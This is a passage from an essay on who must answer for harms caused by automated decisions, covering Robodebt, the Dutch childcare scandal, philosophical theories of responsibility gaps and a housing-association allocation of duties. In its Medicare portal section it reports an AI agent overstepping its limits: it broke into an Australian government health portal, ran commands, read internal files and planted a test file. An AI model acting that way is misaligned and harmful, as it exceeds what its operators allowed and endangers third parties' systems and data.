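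In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive for cases that depend on fault. If a claimant proved that a provider or deployer had breached a relevant duty, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. Both rejected job applicants and people with physical injuries could have used this presumption. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. These claims therefore still depend on each country's rules about fault, and the victim usually has to prove how the program reached its result.

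### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover social security payments it believed people had wrongly received. The fullest official account is the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, delivered in July 2023.

The scheme compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the yearly totals that employers had reported to the tax office. Where the two differed, people had to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the program often spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights. For example, a student might earn A$1,300 a fortnight in a shop for half the year, then have no shifts for the other half and correctly claim benefits. Her yearly total of A$16,900,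 spread over 26 fortnights, is A$650 a fortnight, so she would appear to have failed to declare A$650 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The program would then calculate a debt.

Officials had sometimes averaged income before, but they had usually checked with employers as well. The new scheme removed most of this checking and left people to prove that they owed nothing. It also broke the law, because entitlement to benefits depended on what people had actually earned each fortnight.

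Several people could have stopped the scheme. In 2014, before it began, lawyers in the social security policy department advised that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. The 2015 cabinet proposal omitted the need to change the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that debts based on averaging alone were invalid. The department did not challenge his rulings in a higher tribunal or apply them to anyone else, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so people who appealed to Carney might escape a debt while others continued to receive the same kind. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also examined the scheme in 2017, and the Royal Commission later found that officials had misled his office.

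The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt against Deanna Amato was unlawful. By then, according to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021, it had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission.

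Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when the proposal went to the cabinet and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled by not asking the obvious question of why his department no longer thought the law needed changing. Morrison rejected the finding. She also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, had in Holmes's view done nothing of substance when she learned it was illegal. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred some people to other bodies for possible civil or criminal action.

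The consequences were mild compared with the findings. Campbell resigned from a senior defence post soon after the report. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell and another former head of the department, had broken the code of conduct 97 times between them. It could punish only those who still worked for the government. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, partly because it expected to find little new evidence. An inspector then found that the commission's head should have stayed out of the decision because he knew one of the six, and in February 2025 the commission agreed to investigate.

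The state refunded what it had collected from the victims and added A$112 million in the first settlement, then agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. The money came from taxpayers, including many of the victims.

The scheme was not opaque in the way that worried Matthias, because dividing by 26 is a very simple automated step. People had to work to hide the error. Thompson's problem of many hands describes the case better than a responsibility gap does. Holmes largely solved that problem because she could compel ministers and officials to testify and hand over documents. The tenant's ombudsman probably would not have such powers.

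### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software handled less of the process and parliament spread responsibility more widely. The Dutch tax administration paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and checked their entitlement later. From 2013 a program that learned from earlier cases scored applications by how likely they were to be wrong, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. The program took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 was unlawful and discriminatory.

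The program only selected which parents to review. Officials then decided the consequences, based on their reading of the law. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her whole share of the childcare bill lost the allowance for the entire year. If she had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €200 of her own contribution, she might have to repay all €10,000. Fraud investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, without first establishing what each had done. Officials refused many of these parents ordinary repayment plans on the grounds that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

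In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, warned in a memo that the administration had acted wrongly towards one such group and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the same group's treatment that August. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, kept upholding the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed officials to reclaim a proportionate amount.

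In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee of inquiry found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax administration, but also the parliament that had passed the harsh law and the administrative judges who had applied it for years. In Naumov and Tao's formal terms, this looks more like diffusion of responsibility than a responsibility gap. Ministers could have changed the policy, parliament could have amended the law, and the Council of State could have interpreted it less strictly, as it did in 2019 without any change to the text.

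Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, but he stayed on as caretaker prime minister and formed a new government with the same four parties a year later. A junior finance minister, Menno Snel, had already resigned in 2019, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of his party. Public prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity for acts that only it can perform. The Data Protection Authority fined the administration €2.75 million, a payment from one public body to another. The government promised at least €30,000 to each of the tens of thousands of parents it recognised as victims.

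Bovens's ways of choosing whom to call to account help explain how the two inquiries differ. Holmes judged each person by their own contribution, while the Dutch committee concentrated on institutions. When a whole cabinet resigns, nobody has to work out what any minister knew, and the same ministers can return together. The Australian inquiry gave victims a clearer account of who had done what, but Holmes's findings did not punish anyone, and the bodies that could were slow, limited or reluctant.

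### The Medicare portal

Australia now has a case in which software took a harmful step that no person had chosen. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a program that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. Someone had set it to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to make the server run commands sent through the site's public reporting page, then read internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

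Nobody at OpenAI had asked its agent to break into an Australian government health portal. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) quotes the company's statement that "Our models took actions we did not intend." Even if that is true, there is still a good deal to answer for, because people chose to give an agent without the usual safeguards an open-ended question and access to live websites, and nobody noticed what it had done until a review of old test runs in August. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call this a control gap. The people who set up the test are the obvious ones to ask about it, much as the head of housing has to answer for the four minutes.

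The argument in Australia has largely been about what people did after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts 84 days between the breach and the notice. OpenAI sent the notice to a mailbox that the public uses to report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

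Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" and complained about how late the notice came and how it was given. No engineer or manager had to explain the test in public. In Bovens's terms, the government treated the company as the actor and called on its chief executive to answer for it. It also set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

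A prosecution would be complicated because computer offences usually require someone to have intended the access and known that it was unauthorised. A software agent's persistence does not amount to a person's intention. Under Australian federal law, a court can attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, which is close to List and Pettit's idea that an organisation can be at fault in its own right. But the law normally requires an employee, agent or officer to have carried out the act, and it was written when "agent" meant a person. A prosecutor might have to argue that the software was a tool through which the company acted.

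Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. They show that the warning moved slowly through the agencies and that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

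## How should responsibility be assigned so that someone can answer?

Catherine Holmes needed the powers of a royal commission to find out who had done what in Robodebt. An organisation can spare its victims some of that search by deciding in advance who must answer for each step. Philosophers have proposed several ways to do this, and they disagree mainly about whether a person can become responsible just because she or someone else says so.

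### Control that someone can trace

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners and many governments agreed that people should keep such control, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person's presence is not enough for such control, because her whole task might be to press a button when a light comes on.

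Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions. On this theory, a person controls an action only if whatever produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic man may see every reason to go into the street and help someone, but if his fear keeps him indoors, he lacks this control. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin her own method and can't blame it for the result. They extend both requirements to systems made up of people and machines.

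The first becomes the *tracking* condition, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They test this by asking whether the system would have behaved differently if the facts had been different, a question taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In one of their examples, a British naval defence system in the Falklands War classed an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because the French used Exocets, although Argentina had fired it. The system responded to the type of missile rather than to who had launched it, which was what its commanders cared about.

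The housing association's learning program fails the same test. It recommended court action against the cleaner after he had found steady work, and would have done so if he hadn't. But the test applies to the whole procedure, including the people in it. If the manager phones the cleaner and his answer can change the outcome, the procedure tracks his circumstances even though the program doesn't. An organisation can also limit the situations a machine has to handle. A driverless car that can't cope with cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane, and the association could keep tenants with irregular hours out of the program.

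The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who helps to design or use the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may justly react to her because of those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. Nobody then meets the condition. The association could easily be in this position, with a statistician at the supplier who knows that the forecasts are poor for people with irregular hours and a manager who knows that tenants will blame her.

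Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an airline pilot to show how responsibility can trace back to an earlier moment. The pilot should normally leave a modern aircraft's collision-avoidance system alone, but he may sometimes have to overrule it. Before he flies, he ought to check that his cockpit will let him do his duty, or have someone check it for him. If he neglects this and later cannot avoid a collision, he may be responsible for it. If he relied on a careless inspector, the inspector may be responsible. A housing manager would likewise have to ask, before accepting the post, whether four minutes is long enough to catch a wrong recommendation. If she says it isn't and the head of housing changes nothing, responsibility for the mistakes she has no time to catch traces back to the head of housing.

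The main weakness of the tracing condition is that it requires understanding but not the power to act on it. The supplier's statistician might know exactly where the forecasts fail, and feel that tenants could justly be angry with her, without being able to withdraw the program or warn the association. She would still meet the condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word it. They say they want people who are able to prevent harm, so the condition should probably include the power to do so. Even then, it would only identify the people who could answer, without settling which of them has to.

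### Agreeing to answer

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior commander should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever the autonomous weapons under her command do. They called this a "blank check" and compared it with a patient's consent to the risks of an operation. The agreement would certainly identify a person to hold to account, but Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that it could not make her blameworthy. If the commander did nothing wrong, blaming her is a mistake, and her agreement doesn't change that, just as nobody has reason to hate a person merely because she declares herself hateful. If she did do something wrong, she is to blame whether she agreed or not. Criminal law sometimes punishes people without fault, but mostly for lesser offences that carry little stigma, unlike killing civilians.

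Kiener thinks people can take on something milder, a duty to explain the harm, which may also require them to apologise, follow up on the victim's wellbeing and try to stop it happening again. He compares this to a promise. If I promise to help a friend move house, my friend gains a claim on me that he can insist on or waive. Someone who makes herself answerable after an accident gives the victim a similar claim and an active part in what happens next. The person must have been involved in developing or using the system, because a stranger's offer would seem meaningless or insulting. An offer is worth more the closer the person was to the outcome and the more her contribution mattered.

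One objection is that nobody may come forward. Kiener replies that it is sometimes wrong not to, when the harm is severe and no one else could answer meaningfully. But he accepts that this doesn't guarantee anyone will, and suggests that employers make answerability a condition of certain posts. This is fairer than the blank check, since the person risks an uncomfortable conversation rather than a conviction. The housing association could require the manager, in her contract, to explain every notice she signs.

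Such a clause may achieve very little if the supplier keeps the program's weights secret, because the manager has then promised an explanation that she can't give. If I promise to lend a friend money I don't have, I take on a duty, but my friend still doesn't get the loan. The association should therefore assign the duty to explain only together with the information needed to fulfil it.

### When nobody is at fault

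Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, asks when anyone should step in after a harm for which nobody is fully responsible. By filling a gap he means that someone does what a responsible person would have had to do, such as apologising or paying compensation. He thinks this is appropriate if:

1. the harm is more than trivial
2. the gap was unavoidable, or there was good reason to let it arise
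3. somebody is able to address the harm
4. doing so would achieve something that responsibility is for, such as explanation or redress
5. there are reasons to call on a particular person
6. there is no other acceptable way to achieve the same thing

Suppose the association tested its program properly and the manager rang the cleaner before choosing court action, but the cleaner got his steady job only after the eviction. Nobody did anything wrong, and the association had good reason to use a program that makes fewer mistakes than its staff, but the harm is serious. The association can still explain the decision and help him find another home. Responsibility is for things like explanation and redress, not for satisfying a bare desire for revenge. The head of housing is the natural person to ask, since she decided to use the program.

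Under the sixth condition, nobody should have to bear the cleaner's loss personally, because an insurance fund could compensate him without anyone taking responsibility for it. The condition has a different result for explanations, because only a person can tell him why the association trusted the forecast.

Da Silva's fifth condition is meant to keep organisations from choosing scapegoats. In one of his cases, a shipping company gives a middle manager a mostly symbolic post whose complicated job description makes him fully responsible for every crash. In another, several teams have built a medical program, and the licence requires a named person to be responsible for its errors. A lottery picks the team that must supply the name, and that team votes for its least popular member, who did little of the work.

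He thinks the burden can be unjust even when the person did contribute. If a diagnostic program benefits many patients, it is unfair to make one of its programmers answer for all its mistakes as a condition of selling it. The philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Holly Lawford-Smith are more permissive. They imagine a corporation that has contaminated a water supply and asks a night worker, who had nothing to do with it, to resign and make a large donation on its behalf. They accept this if the worker is free to refuse and receives a generous package. But the worker could not tell the people who drank the water why it happened, so the arrangement does not provide answerability, even if it is fair to the worker.

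Da Silva's conditions require reasons to call on a particular person, but they leave open the hardest choice, whether the people who steered a group should answer for it or all its members should. He sees problems with both. An association that has to name someone in a contract before anything goes wrong needs a more definite answer.

### Following the benefit

Gong (2025) proposes in *Closing the Responsibility Gap* that responsibility should go mainly to whoever voluntarily took the earlier step that left the situation out of control, expecting to benefit personally from taking it. Gong holds that, in theory, every responsibility gap contains at least one such person.

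In the cleaner's case, this might be a supplier that profits from the sale, or a head of housing whose bonus depends on collecting arrears. Other tenants may also have gained, through lower rents, but they took no such step, so the rule does not apply to them. The rule has some intuitive appeal, because people who run a risk for their own gain seem to have less reason to complain when they are held responsible for the result.

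How well Gong's rule works depends on what counts as a personal benefit. Suppose the head of housing has a fixed salary and bought the program because tenants were waiting months for a decision. If only money counts, she expected no benefit, and there may be responsibility gaps in which nobody meets Gong's condition. If the satisfaction of running a better office counts, the condition excludes almost nobody. Kiener's argument also applies here, since a careful buyer does not deserve blame merely because she stood to gain. The rule seems best suited to deciding who pays, and it gives the association a good reason to make the supplier share the cost of mistakes.

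### Sharing it out

In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) divide the duties between the people who make a tool and the people who use it. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but a program classes it as benign. The program is more accurate than he is, and nobody can inspect its reasoning. He defers to the program and doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies. Lang and colleagues would have the developers take responsibility for anticipating errors and preventing their repetition, and the hospital and its clinicians take responsibility for explaining the program's results to patients and answering for the harm.

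Lang and colleagues don't think any of these people is to blame, but they think it would be wrong for these people to walk away from the result, because all of them adopted the program knowing that it would make some mistakes nobody could predict or explain. Lang and colleagues borrow the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of forced supererogation, in which a person must either do more than duty requires or do something wrong for which nobody could blame her.

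This looks unfair to the radiologist, who was arguably obliged to follow the more accurate program and must now answer for doing so. Lang and colleagues reply that sharing the burden makes it much lighter. It does, but even a lighter burden needs a justification, and theirs is that the person chose the tool. That justification fits the developer and the hospital much better than a radiologist who found the program already installed on his first day. Lang and colleagues leave open whether their scheme would suit other fields, but think it may work where there is a clear organisational structure, which a housing association has.

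Sharing responsibility can also go too far. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people are often answerable without having agreed to it. Causing a harm is enough if they had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. A lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own still owes the parents an account of what happened, even if it is short. If the lorry drives itself, there may be software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and a user who all had such a duty. Kiener concludes that the problem is an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. If each of these people explains only one part and refers the parents to the next, the parents may be nearly as frustrated as if no one had answered.

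Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, assigns responsibility still more widely. She draws on Karl-Otto Apel, who held that everyone who can take part in public argument shares responsibility for finding and solving common problems, and on Iris Marion Young, who wrote about exploitation in sweatshops. Young thought that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, including its victims, who have the strongest motive to change it and know it firsthand. For Buddeberg, being responsible means justifying your actions to the people they affect, which includes asking whether the rules themselves are just.

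She acknowledges that the prospects against powerful companies are poor, but argues that the duty to oppose injustice doesn't depend on the chance of success. This may be right, but a tenant can't contact everyone who shares a responsibility. Apel partly answers this worry, because he thought people share responsibility for making sure that somebody gets each task. This suggests that the association's tenants and staff should share the work of criticising the arrears rule, while a named person has to call the meeting and reply to their criticisms.

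### Who answers for what in the housing association

These proposals suggest treating explanation, blame and payment differently. An organisation can decide in advance who must explain a decision, if it gives them the information they need. It can't assign blame in advance, because blame depends on fault, but it can define what would count as a fault at each step. It can assign payment regardless of fault.

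| Step | Who must explain | Who may be blamed | Who must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: when arrears become a case | Head of housing | Head of housing, if she set eight weeks without asking whom it would harm | Association |
| Facts: the rent account | Systems manager | Systems manager, for ignoring warnings; rent officer, if there was time for the checks | Association, which may recover the cost from the software supplier |
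| Options: the program's list and recommendation | Head of housing | Supplier, if it hid known weaknesses; head of housing, if she never tested the program | Association, which may recover the cost from the supplier |
| Choice | Housing manager | Housing manager, if she had the time and means to check | Association |
| Consultation | Chair of the tenants' panel | Panel members, if they approved files they had not read | Association |
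| Execution: sending the notice | Systems manager | Systems manager, if a notice went out during an appeal | Association |
| Review of the rule | Chair of the board | Board members, if they ignored reports of wrongful evictions | Association, preferably through insurance |

The last column hardly varies because the tenant's contract is with the association. He shouldn't have to wait while the association argues with its suppliers about who made the mistake. Insurance would also keep a large claim from raising other tenants' rents all at once.

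The second column lists only one person for each step, although several people may know something useful. For example, the head of housing has to explain the program's options because she bought it and can write a right to the supplier's information into the contract. But the tenant can't be expected to know which step went wrong, so the housing manager should take his question, whatever it is about, and collect the answers from the others. The patients in Liège wanted much the same from their doctors, in that they wanted one identifiable person behind the decision.

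In the case of the tenant who had paid his rent, the manager would have to add explanations from the systems manager and the head of housing to her own. The systems manager had ignored the warning and would have good reason to give a poor account, so the person who explains a step should not also judge the explanation. The panel could judge the explanations if it had the power to call for the records.

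None of this works if the people named in the table can ignore it. The notice could lapse if the tenant asks for an explanation and does not receive one within, say, 14 days, which would enforce the arrangement without anyone having to decide who was at fault. The association would then lose time and rent whenever somebody failed to answer, and would have a reason to find out why.

### What the owner needs

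The table makes the housing manager answerable for the choice. Whether that is fair depends on what the association gives her.

She needs the power to reject every option on the list without the file going to court by default. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for medicine. Its requirements include a ban on forced automation and the primacy of the clinician's judgement.

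She can't explain a choice that relied on the program unless she knows the program's reasons. Knowing them is unlikely to make her more careful, though. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that when a program confirms a doctor's first opinion, the doctor accepts the agreement uncritically and gets the case wrong in 5 to 30 per cent of decisions. Programs that disclosed their reasoning did not meaningfully reduce these errors.

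A record of her own reasons may do more. If she writes down a first view before she sees the recommendation, and adds a sentence if she changes her mind, the association can tell how often the program changes her view and whether the change is for the better. The record also helps her answer for the decision months later, when she has forgotten the tenant. If the head of housing later says that the manager should have noticed something, the file will show what she had in front of her.

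She also needs a way to get the rule changed. After a year she will know that people who are paid quarterly keep turning up in her files although they always settle their debts. Someone who can change the threshold must be required to reply to her, or she will keep defending to tenants a rule she thinks is wrong. She doesn't need to be able to change the threshold herself, and there are good reasons why she shouldn't.

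Buddeberg writes that a human overseer needs, among other things, to understand the system, to be able to weigh what is morally and legally relevant, and to be free from time pressure. Time is the easiest of these conditions to check, because anyone can work out how much is available for each file from the number of files.

### Three hundred files a day

Suppose one manager has to approve 300 files a day. She works for seven and a half hours, and meetings and breaks take up one of them, so she has 390 minutes:

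390 / 300 = 1.3 minutes, or 78 seconds for each file.

If one tenant in a hundred asks her for an explanation, and each explanation takes half an hour, she spends another 90 minutes explaining and has one minute left for each file.

A decision she could answer for takes longer. She might need three minutes to read the file and note a first view, two to read the program's reasons, eight to ring the tenant and two to write down her own reasons. At 15 minutes each, she could make 26 such decisions a day, and the association would need 12 managers for the 300. These figures are rough, but even at five minutes each she could make only 78.

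She might accept most recommendations at a glance and look properly at the rest. If a glance takes half a minute, the number *n* that she can look at properly is limited by

15n + 0.5 × (300 − n) ≤ 390,

which allows 16 files. Her power to reject any of the 300 is in practice a power to examine 16 of them. If the program is wrong about one file in ten, 30 will be wrong, so she couldn't deal with them all even if somebody told her which they were. Making her answerable for the 300 would turn her into one of Da Silva's scapegoats.

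The association can hire more managers or give her fewer decisions. The second is reasonable if she keeps the right ones. A tenant can turn down a repayment plan, and the association can revise it, but a lost home is very hard to restore. So every file that might lead to court should get the full 15 minutes. One manager can be responsible for up to 16 such files a day. If there are 60, they take 900 minutes and the other 240 files take 120 minutes, so the association would need three managers.

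The head of housing, not the manager, owns the files that the manager only glances at. The letters should carry the head of housing's name, because her rule decided those cases and she can change it. If one recipient in a hundred asked why, she would have two or three explanations to give on most days, and she would soon hear if the rule was going wrong.
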